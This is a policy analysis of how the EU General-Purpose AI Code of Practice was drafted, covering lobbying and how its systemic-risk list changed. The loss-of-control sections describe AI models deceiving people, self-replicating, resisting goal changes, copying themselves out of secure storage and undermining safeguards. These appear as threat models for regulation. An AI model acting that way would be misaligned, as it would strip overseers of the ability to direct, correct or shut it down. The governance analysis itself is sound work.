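Google complained of the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the head count. By Caroli's figures, model providers made up 4 percent of the opening plenary and industry 21 percent, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. The plenary had no vote on the text, but numbers mattered in the online meetings, where votes decided which questions the chairs would answer. A developer's technical question about the cost of a test could easily have missed the top ten, which is a fair reason for holding some discussions elsewhere.

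A better reason for the workshops is that companies knew things the drafters needed to know, such as how long a serious evaluation takes and which safeguards had already failed in practice. Companies could also refuse to sign the code. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Caroli warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and become a "void and purposeless exercise". Even some advocates of strict rules accepted the workshops. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, he and Caroli (2025) called the arrangement "understandable" because companies would have to implement the rules, but pointed out that civil society had nothing equivalent.

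This argument is strongest for the safety rules, because often only the developer has the test results for an unreleased model, whereas anyone can study copyright law. The safety chairs therefore had at least as much reason as the copyright chairs to listen to companies, although several of the safety chairs knew the technology well enough to challenge what they heard.

But the need for technical knowledge does not justify leaving other participants uninformed. The Commission held the workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. It promised everyone in the plenary "high-level" minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. Without minutes, a civil society group could not answer a company's claim that a rule was unworkable, because it did not know about the claim.

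### Private meetings and national governments

One chair published a record of his other contacts. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* covers the copyright co-chair's meetings from November 2024 to June 2025. He met technology companies at least nine times, including OpenAI twice and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft once each. He also met music and scientific publishers, a German news agency and Getty Images. Some of these meetings took place in April and May, so both sides still had a chance to influence him after the last survey for written comments had closed.

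The safety chairs do not seem to have published a similar list. Peukert's record shows that a chair could meet companies privately, but not how often Bengio, Samwald or Schaake did so.

National governments were another route to the drafters, because their representatives on the AI Board met the chairs during the drafting. Microsoft and Google sent lobby papers to member states. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, declares an interest in the Code and in safety standards for models. The same register holds an unsigned industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Over two pages, it criticizes the copyright rules, the disclosure of training data and mandatory risk assessment by third parties, which it says could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It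 also asks for the risk list to include only risks that developers can effectively mitigate in the model itself. The paper treats the Code as a single negotiation, although different people were drafting its parts.

### What the campaigners established

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, some confidential. They concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to obtain a much weaker Code.

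There is good evidence of unequal access, much of it from the Commission's own announcements, but the Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His account is hard to reconcile with the Commission's October 2024 announcement, which offered providers workshops "in addition to" the working-group discussions open to everyone.

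The evidence that access changed the text is less direct. The campaigners compared companies' requests with the changes in the third draft. Google and Microsoft, for example, used identical wording to argue that large-scale discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This match is suspicious, but the chairs could have reached the same view from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Several important sources are anonymous. Because both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, they also had more reason to look for requests that succeeded than for requests that failed. Some did fail, or at least the rules became stricter despite them. Caroli noted that the second draft, written after the first workshops, increased how often companies should review their safety frameworks from once a year to every six months.

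The investigation contains surprisingly little about catastrophic risk. The losses it describes in detail concern discrimination and copyright. An anonymous employee of a non-profit that works on AI governance said that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but added that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If that impression is right, the safety chairs faced less resistance from companies than their colleagues did. Their separate status might have helped, but so might the companies' priorities, since copyright rules affected the data that every developer's business depended on.

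There does not yet seem to be an academic study of the drafting process. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in passing that industry participation had shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but their paper was about AI agents and did not investigate how the drafters worked. Other commentators disagree about who had too much power. MediaLaws objected that participants never wrote any of the text and that the schedule favoured organisations with large staffs. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, complained that academics, many without legal expertise, were leading a "top-down effort" with no procedural rules. It also claimed that Parliament had no input and the member states had no oversight. At least the claim about Parliament goes too far, because the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's third draft lists meetings with both Parliament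 and the member states. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) instead praised a "transparent, inclusive process" from which other governments could learn.

### The support contractors

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process. Wavestone, a French consultancy, led the group, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to model providers.

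- Wavestone had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant since 2023. It received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code.
- Accenture, which earns money from generative AI services and works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

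Under EU rules, the Commission must reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect the contractor's impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view". In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Their complaint focused on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

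How much the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said that they handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, and the other two contractors did not reply. The summaries are worrying because most participants depended on written comments, while providers could repeat their points to the chairs in workshops. Nobody has shown that a summary was slanted. If one had been, separate working groups would have offered little protection, because the contract covered the whole Code.

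### Pressure from outside the drafting process

In early 2025, after the second draft, Meta wrote in a confidential lobby paper that the text was "regulatory overreach" and "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". In February its head of global policy said the company would not sign the Code as it then stood.

The Commission's own priorities were shifting in ways that helped such arguments. It had dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and at the Paris AI summit in February its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of making Europe a leading "AI continent". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, promised there that the Code would create no "extra burden". US Vice President JD Vance warned at the same summit that regulation could kill the technology. By March, as Fortune (2025) reported, some lawmakers who had helped shape the Act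 feared that the EU was preparing to dilute its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration.

In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing adoption of the Code in its current form, with copies to several European governments. The letter isn't public, but Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) cites people familiar with it who said the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome. One of them said the Mission also asked the EU to halt the phased introduction of the whole AI Act until the Commission had dealt with American concerns. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission refused to give way.

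An AI Office official said US companies were still engaging with the Code (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The official called them "very proactive" and saw no change in their attitude under the Trump administration. The official attributed the missed May deadline to requests for more consultation time, while Caroli and Uuk put the delay down partly to criticism from US companies and the administration. Both explanations may be true, since a company that wants weaker rules also has a reason to ask for more time.

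European companies then asked for a longer delay. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and warned that companies could not comply with rules that did not exist in workable form. On 3 July, the heads of 46 large European companies requested a two-year pause for the rules on general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the July letter, although he had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. The Commission published the Code a week later, and the duties took effect on schedule. On the day the Code was published, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final text still imposed a "disproportionate burden".

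### The closed final months

The outside pressure did not stop the Code, but it coincided with the least visible part of the drafting. After the comment period ended in March, the chairs and the AI Office worked on the final version in private. They spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible", according to Caroli and Uuk.

Some companies may have seen more than that. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director and may well have had good sources, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't name any. Oueslati also co-wrote the paper on AI agents, so that paper's remark about industry influence is not independent support. Peukert's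 list confirms early access only for governments. He discussed the "final version" with Germany, Italy and Finland between 25 and 27 June, about a week before other participants got an overview at the closing plenary on 3 July. The list records his later meetings with companies as discussions of the third draft.

The safety rules also changed in these months. The day before the Code was published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that MEPs from several parties had protested against the last-minute removal of public transparency and "the weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions". The safety chairs were responsible for those provisions. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two MEPs who led Parliament's monitoring of the Act, were more positive after publication. In CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes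 GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledge the lobbying and geopolitical pressure but judge that the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society.

After publication, outsiders had no obvious way to get an individual rule changed. When an MEP asked the Commission to correct the Code's treatment of energy reporting, it answered that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify this position (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

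Companies also had leverage because the Code needed their signatures, and dividing up the drafting could not change that. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether large US companies signed, and that this let those companies weaken it by threatening to refuse. In May 2025 the AI Office official told Kroet that signing only parts of the Code was not yet an option. A company that objected to the copyright rules could therefore threaten not to sign the safety rules either, even though different people had written them. That link weakened only when companies could sign the chapters separately.

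## How weapons, cyber-attack and loss-of-control risks fared across four drafts

Companies had the access and leverage to press for a shorter list of mandatory risks, and the list shrank from six entries to five and then four. The three catastrophic risks, weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control, stayed on it throughout, as did manipulation, which threatens elections and fundamental rights more than lives. The two entries removed were large-scale discrimination and automated AI research, though another entry still covers part of the second.

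The descriptions of the risks changed more than the risks' names. The table shows each entry in the first draft, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 1.1 of the third draft and the final chapter.

| Entry | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Dual-use science that enables weapons attacks | Enabling attacks, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors | Attacks or accidents; also covers greater impact | Increase in impact must be significant; adds release, distribution and materials |
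| Cyber offence | Offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | Capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Adds operational use | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact; techniques become examples |
| Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | "Loss of human oversight", with a threat to public safety or another systemic risk | Old name returns, with a long list of capabilities and tendencies | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
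| Automated AI research | Separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and misinformation on a large scale | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Distorting behaviour so that people take harmful decisions | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers |
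| Discrimination | Separate entry | Separate entry | Optional | Example for the company's open search |

### Weapons and cyber-attack

The weapons entry became broader over the drafts. In December 2024 the drafters' main example was a model that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors, so that a novice can do what used to take a specialist. In March 2025 they added accidents and models that increase the impact of a weapon. A model that is of little use to a novice may still help an experienced team build a deadlier weapon, which the earlier wording did not clearly cover. The final version narrows the entry slightly by requiring the increase in impact to be significant, but the chairs also extended it to the release and distribution of weapons and to the materials for them.

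The protection for legitimate research moved from a note in the second draft's entry to a recital in the final chapter. The recital, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical capabilities.

The cyber entry narrowed early. In the European Commission's first draft, it covered offensive capabilities "such as vulnerability discovery or exploitation". Security teams routinely look for vulnerabilities in their own software, so many models that can read code might have qualified. From December, the entry covered only capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. This was a reasonable reading of the Act's definition, and it removed little that could be called catastrophic.

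The final text also made a smaller change to the description of cyber risk. In the European Commission's third draft, the cyber risk "includes" automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, so a company had to cover all four. The final text lists the same four techniques after "e.g.", which gives a company more room to argue that one of them is irrelevant to its model.

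### Loss of control

The first draft covered loss of control in a single line about "powerful autonomous" models. The second draft renamed it "loss of human oversight" and linked it to threats to public safety and other systemic risks. The March draft restored the old name because stakeholders had found it clearer, and added a long list of what the risk includes, such as self-replication, deception and resistance to attempts to change a model's goals. For the final text, the chairs defined the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

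The definition is an improvement, because a tester can check whether a model follows a changed instruction or stops when told to. It is also wider than the March version, which covered only autonomous models and only failures that might lead to large-scale threats or another systemic risk. The practical difference is probably small, because in cases of doubt companies must still interpret the list by considering the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

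In other respects the loss-of-control entry became weaker. The second and third drafts referred to the inability to "oversee" models, which covered cases where people can switch off a model but cannot follow what it is doing. The final definition does not mention oversight. It now treats deception, self-replication and the other behaviours as things from which the risk "may emerge". It is also the only entry without the words "this includes", which still set a minimum in the final entries for weapons, cyber-attack and manipulation.

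Some related content appears elsewhere in the chapter. For example, the glossary counts AI models among the insiders a company must guard against, because a model might copy itself out of secure storage. The chairs also list, as an example of a safeguard, a defence against a model that tries to undermine its other safeguards.

### Automated AI research

The first draft treated automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers, as a risk because it could greatly speed up development and lead to unpredictable new models. The entry applied even without any loss of control.

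Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2024), published on 12 December, that automating research is neither a risk nor a hazard on its own, though it might make other risks worse. A week later, the second draft moved automated research into "loss of human oversight" and added it to a list of capabilities that companies had to consider in their analysis. The drafters explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". This is the same argument Hugging Face had made in comments it had already sent them, but other participants may have made it too.

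Early revisions mostly moved the content rather than narrowing it. The third draft still covered autonomous AI research that could lead to new systemic-risk models "without adequate risk mitigations". The main narrowing came in the closed final round, when the chairs dropped that phrase.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to do most of the research on its successor. Staff can direct the model and shut it down at any time, but the successor is ready months before anyone has built safeguards for it. The first draft would have required the developer to assess this as a separate risk, and the third draft's wording also covers it. In the final text, the mandatory entry covers automated research only if it might cause people to lose control of a model. The developer could still identify the wider danger in its open search, because the capability to automate AI research remains on the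 list of risk sources, but it would decide for itself whether the danger was systemic.

The AI Office would at least learn about the practice, because a company has to describe in its Model Report how it uses the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

### Manipulation

The first draft's broad entry on manipulation included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", and it named both disinformation and misinformation. The second draft dropped both terms and limited the entry to large-scale, harmful manipulation that depends on advanced capabilities.

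In March the drafters shifted the focus from public debate to people's decisions. The entry now covered a model only if it distorted someone's behaviour so that they took a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if significant, large-scale harm was likely to result. It named fraud as an example. A campaign that changed what millions of people believed, but not yet what they did, would have been hard to fit under this wording.

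The final text is wider than the March version because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and no longer requires that a decision was changed. It drops the mention of fraud, and it now lists "false content" as one of the examples for a company's open search.

The chairs also removed a useful guide to deciding whether the risk existed. Under the third draft, the risk existed unless a company could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable a system to use certain manipulative techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The final entry omits both this burden of proof on the company and the official description of the techniques.

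### How the drafters chose the risks

In the first draft, the drafters listed the risks and then asked participants what considerations should decide whether a risk is systemic. They set out the considerations they had used only in the second draft, five weeks later. Some of these may have guided the list from the start, while others may have come from the consultation or been added to justify choices already made.

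Beyond the elements of the Act's definition, the second draft has two sets of considerations. Four concern the nature of the harm:

- It can happen faster than defences can respond.
- It can set off further harms.
- It is very difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause a great deal of it.

The practical considerations were whether the risk was recognised in major international documents, whether a provider could assess it at the model level, and whether existing work had shown that aspects of it could be assessed. The documents included the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety.

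Biological weapons and large cyber-attacks fit these considerations well. Loss of control could be fast and irreversible, but practice for assessing it was less established in 2024. Manipulation fits worst, because a campaign may take months and its effect depends on where and how people use the model, which the provider may not see.

The drafters removed the practical considerations in March, explaining that these might change and could depend on each company's circumstances. In the final chapter, only the elements from the Act's definition are "essential". Speed, irreversibility and the other characteristics only contribute, so a risk can be listed without having all of them. International recognition still has a role, because the appendix states that the list takes international approaches and recital 110 into account.

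### Hugging Face's objections

Hugging Face argued that the list gave too much weight to remote dangers and missed the more likely ones. It expected most large-scale harm to be unintentional and to result from companies deploying immature systems too widely. For example, AI-written code might cause a global computer outage like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, or a system might mishandle decisions about unemployment benefits. Evidence about such failures already existed, and developers could work together to study them.

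Hugging Face also thought the list would favour its larger competitors, because small and open developers rely on shared, published methods. If scientists do not agree on how to measure a risk, a large company can set up its own test programme, but a small one has no shared method to use. Hugging Face has an obvious commercial interest in light duties for open developers, but its point about shared methods is sound.

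In *EU AI Act* (2025), its response to the third draft, Hugging Face accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk with specific scenarios and measurable effects, but rejected the other three risks on the draft's list.

On biological risk, Hugging Face quoted a study which found that current language models "do not pose an immediate risk". That finding looked dated within five months, by which time three leading developers had taken the precautions that METR recorded. The developers considered the possibility of danger serious enough to act on, though their precautions do not prove that a model is dangerous.

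Hugging Face called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario than to a hazard". It dismissed the research the drafters had cited, because most of it came from companies that profit from making their models look powerful and that had disclosed little about the systems they tested. Its earlier complaint that the term had no clear definition was fair when the entry was a single line. The final definition partly answers that complaint, but in November 2025 Apollo Research still published a whole report, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, on the degrees and dynamics of loss of control, which suggests that the concept needed more work.

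Opinion is still divided on how likely loss of control is. A House of Lords Library briefing describes the pathways to it as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. But autonomous systems already exist, including the agents that Gardhouse and colleagues studied. Uncertainty is a weak reason not to assess a risk when the harm might be irreversible, and the chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

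Hugging Face warned, however, that work on speculative dangers would leave too few resources for better-documented ones. This objection is stronger than the comparison with science fiction because it would hold even if the listed risks were real.

Its criticism of the manipulation entry was the most persuasive. It found no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in spreading misinformation on online platforms. It also objected that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant. That was not quite fair to the third draft, which referred to the Commission's guidelines, but it was a fairer criticism of the final text, which dropped the reference.

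Other specialists were happier with the result. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos recommended the chapter and said he had never seen such good taxonomies of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. He was praising the appendix on sources of risk more than the choice of the four mandatory risks.

### The burden on small developers

The drafters responded to concerns about small developers by saying that only about five to fifteen companies would have to follow the rules. Hugging Face doubted this because small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best ones, often by starting from open models. It also noted that the third draft usually used "proportionate" to mean proportionate to the risk rather than to company size.

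The safety chairs later came to share part of this concern. In their statement on the final chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to address this, for example by raising the threshold. A year later, the threshold had not changed.

The final chapter does offer some relief. Small companies can give less detail in their Model Reports. A company can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, which reduces some of its duties, if the model:

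- scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks;
- has no materially different risk scenarios;
- gives no other reason to expect more risk.

But the company must know a good deal about the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards. Small developers will rarely know this about a competitor's closed model, so a well-documented open model would be more useful to them.

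### Who asked for loss of control to go

In a footnote to its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face suggested "minimally" moving the three entries it had rejected, including loss of control, to the optional list until the next review, in two years. All three entries stayed, although Hugging Face was on the reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops, which gave them direct access to the chairs.

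There is no sign that the largest developers made a similar request. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported none in the Google and Microsoft lobby papers they saw. This is weak evidence that there was none, since they saw only some of the papers and concentrated on discrimination and copyright. The unsigned industry paper's argument, that the list should include only risks developers can mitigate in the model, would have been easier to use against listing manipulation than against listing biological weapons.

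### Why these entries survived

Separate drafting does not explain the pattern well. The same three groups were responsible for all six entries in the first draft, so every entry had the same protection from bargaining over copyright, yet two still lost their place. Separate groups could at most have protected the list as a whole, and one threat to it came from the AI Office, which all the groups shared. The Office suggested that the lists might belong in guidelines because systemic risk had to mean the same for every provider, including those that did not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, but separating the working groups could not have stopped the AI Office from moving it.

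Recital 110 explains more, because it names all the catastrophic risks. A company could hardly claim that these lay outside the Act, which made them hard to remove. When the first draft appeared, Caroli observed in her analysis for CSIS that the recital already hinted at the elements of the taxonomy. But not every risk it names became mandatory. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a brief by a digital-rights organisation, pointed out that the third draft's mandatory list left out bias and privacy, even though the recital mentions both. The drafters also took disinformation, another of its examples, out of the manipulation entry after one round.

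Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that large developers were already willing to work on. Several of these companies had published safety policies on the same subjects, and the drafters needed their agreement, so they had good reason to start there. The second draft partly supports this, because one of its practical considerations was whether "some general-purpose AI model providers" or others had already shown that a risk could be assessed. A company that already tests its models for help with biological weapons loses little from a rule requiring the test, and may gain if its competitors have to do the same. This would explain why the known lobbying focused on discrimination and copyright.

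Company policies explain the drafts' treatment of weapons and cyber-attack risks more convincingly than their treatment of loss of control and manipulation. Papadatos found that each of the latter two was missing from a leading company's framework.

The chairs' expertise may have mattered more for the loss-of-control entry. Bengio's concern about this risk may have helped, although Samwald's group was responsible for identifying risks. The drafters rewrote the entry in every round and kept it when a provider asked them to make it optional. Technical expertise could explain this, but so could good comments from participants, and the published drafts rarely show who suggested what.

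Manipulation is the hardest entry to explain without the chairs' judgement. It fitted their criteria poorly, company policies did not consistently cover it, and the recital names disinformation instead. In March, the drafters justified dropping other risks by saying that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better. They kept manipulation on the list, though they could have made the same argument about it, since the Act already prohibits some manipulative AI practices and their own entry referred to the guidelines on that prohibition.

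## Why discrimination left the mandatory list

Removing large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list did not weaken the rules on catastrophic risk. It may even have helped them, since companies then had one fewer subject to spend their testing budgets on.

### From one line to "potential consideration"

The first draft, from November 2024, listed discrimination last, in a single line that covered only discrimination that was both illegal and large-scale. CDT Europe objected to both conditions in its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024). It argued that the word "large-scale" might lead companies to neglect small minorities, whom equality law mainly exists to protect. It also argued that the word "illegal" tied the risk to laws whose application to AI was still unclear, and excluded disadvantages that EU equality law does not yet recognise, such as those linked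 to social class. No other entry on the list depended on whether anyone had broken the law.

CDT Europe wanted the entry to cover bias in any decision with serious consequences for a person. It also asked the drafters to list the risks with the best evidence first, or at least to say that the order meant nothing. Otherwise companies might treat the first entries, cyber-attack and weapons, as the priorities.

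In December the drafters kept both conditions but explained the risk better. The entry in the European Commission's second draft describes two ways a biased model could do harm at scale. Many organisations might use it for high-stakes automated decisions, or other developers might build products on it, all of which would inherit the bias. The entry leaves out intentional misuse and protects lawful expression.

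However, the new wording attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, while the draft's first consideration for choosing risks was whether a risk is specific to high-impact *capabilities*. Discrimination fits that consideration poorly, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one. The manipulation entry in the same draft avoided the problem by naming the capabilities the risk depended on, including autonomy and persuasion. This may partly explain why manipulation stayed on the list and discrimination did not.

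Google and Microsoft both asked for the entry on discrimination to be made optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl noticed that their wording was identical. Two competitors are unlikely to choose the same words by chance, so they almost certainly coordinated or copied from a common source. In their lobby papers, the companies also made the legal argument that the Code's requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. The drafters gave partly legal reasons when they made the entry optional.

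In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". After that, a company had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and assess it further only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In a passage that CDT quotes, the drafters wrote that the risks in this appendix were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", but they did not deny that these risks were serious.

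The drafters also stopped requiring risk tiers for anything outside the mandatory list. Under the second draft, a company had to define an unacceptable tier for every risk it identified. CDT valued these tiers as red lines, and it objected that companies would no longer have to set one for any of the fundamental rights risks listed in the appendix.

### The duty to look beyond the list

Discrimination had joined a group of risks, including loss of privacy and sexual abuse imagery, whose own status changed in every version.

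| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Mandatory | A company "may identify" them |
| Second draft | Mandatory | A company commits to considering them, but another passage only invites it to |
| Third draft | Optional in practice | Optional in practice |
| Final text | Example in a compulsory search | Examples in a compulsory search |

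Under the first draft, a company could stop at the six listed risks. The second draft contained two conflicting rules. In the list of risk types, signatories "commit to considering" risks such as surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but in the instructions for identifying risks, the drafters only "invited" companies to draw from the same list. A company that wanted to do little could have relied on the weaker wording to skip these risks.

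Critics called these risks optional in the third draft. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, quoted the word from the drafters' own note on their changes. The sentence they quoted made *risk tiers* optional for these risks, though, not the assessment itself. The distinction probably mattered little in practice, because each company would judge for itself whether a risk was foreseeable and specific enough. For privacy, this left companies with about as much freedom as they had under the first draft. For discrimination it was a large step down. (CDT stated that the third draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but they appear in the list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduce.)

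In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, sixteen organisations and individuals complained that companies would now select risks instead of investigating them. They expected this to weaken other parts of the Code, because outside assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified, and the provider could withhold information about other risks from firms that built products on its model.

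The chairs restored the investigation in the final text by making the open search compulsory, with discrimination among its examples. Compared with November 2024, privacy therefore ended in a stronger position and discrimination in a weaker one.

The search still ends with the same filter, since a risk goes forward only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that dependence on a model's reach appears only among the characteristics that "contribute". The chairs had softened the result for companies' critics but kept the legal reading that produced it.

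### What "specific" has to mean

That reading depends on Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Language models showed bias long before they could help anyone plan a large cyber-attack. The drafters therefore see discrimination as mainly an old fault of the technology rather than one of the new dangers that the stricter duties are for.

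Eight people who had negotiated the Act rejected this in a letter to Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft. Seven were current or former MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament, and Axel Voss, a conservative. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

They wrote that they had never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for which models face the stricter duties with the test for which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities can bring it under those duties, but its provider must then assess every kind of harm that the definition names. They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on, and they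 asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

The letter carried political weight, but its reading of Article 3(65) is incomplete. The negotiators quoted the definition's list of harms and its words about reach, but passed over the word "specific". Reach and foreseeable harm are alternative ways of showing that a risk has a *significant* impact, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. A court would probably also give more weight to the Act's wording than to what some of its negotiators later remembered intending.

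Article 51 gives the critics a better argument. It lets the Commission place a model in the stricter class if its impact, judged partly by its number of users, matches that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities do not. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's account puts R1 below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. If every systemic risk has to be specific to top-level capabilities, a model designated only for its impact might have no systemic risks to assess. Designating it would then achieve nothing, which the legislators can hardly have wanted. However, Article 51 determines which models the duties cover, while Article 3(65) determines which risks they cover, so the example mainly shows that the two provisions fit together badly.

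The recitals support both sides. Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk, which would be odd if they could never meet the definition. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace that passage to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The recital also describes systemic risks as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The negotiators also cited recital 111, which mentions impact due to reach, but the sentence they cited presupposes that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

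In further support, CDT cited the Act's requirement that providers report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, and the Commission's power to write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. These provisions show that the legislators cared about rights in the part of the law on general-purpose models, but not that every risk to rights is systemic.

Hacker and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher of AI, tested several meanings of "specific":

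- *Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk.* Discrimination fails this test, but so does cyber-attack, because older models can help with that too.
- *The risk is much greater in the most advanced models.* Biological weapons pass if a new model gives an attacker far more help than an old one. Discrimination passes only if new models make it markedly worse.
- *The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it.* Writing text would count, so almost any risk passes.

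They would have preferred the last meaning but concluded that the law supports the one based on the level of risk. Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if the term included ordinary abilities such as writing. The AI Office's July 2025 guidelines also assume that only the most advanced models have these capabilities. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, both of which can rise by degrees.

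This reading is the most convincing, though neither side in the dispute gets everything it wanted from it. A company can't dismiss discrimination merely because older models were biased. Critics have to show both that a model could violate many people's rights and that the best models make the problem worse.

Suppose a thousand employers use a new model to rank job applications, and it ranks people lower when their names suggest a foreign origin. If last year's model did the same, the new one has not increased the risk, even though the result is unjust. Now suppose the employers remove the names, but the new model can infer an applicant's origin from small differences in writing style, which the old model could not do. In that case, the new model's greater ability has increased the risk of discrimination.

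Research gives some reason to expect this. CDT cited work on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues cite evidence that implicit bias rises with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. But they note that training on human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, and call the findings mixed overall.

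They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk anyway, largely because organisations are likely to use the most advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more. This argument depends heavily on how widely a model is used, which is not obviously specific to its capabilities, since a cheap older model can have more users than the best one. They also point out that the final Code tells companies to consider discrimination, but this is weaker support because the Code leaves open whether discrimination meets the definition of a systemic risk.

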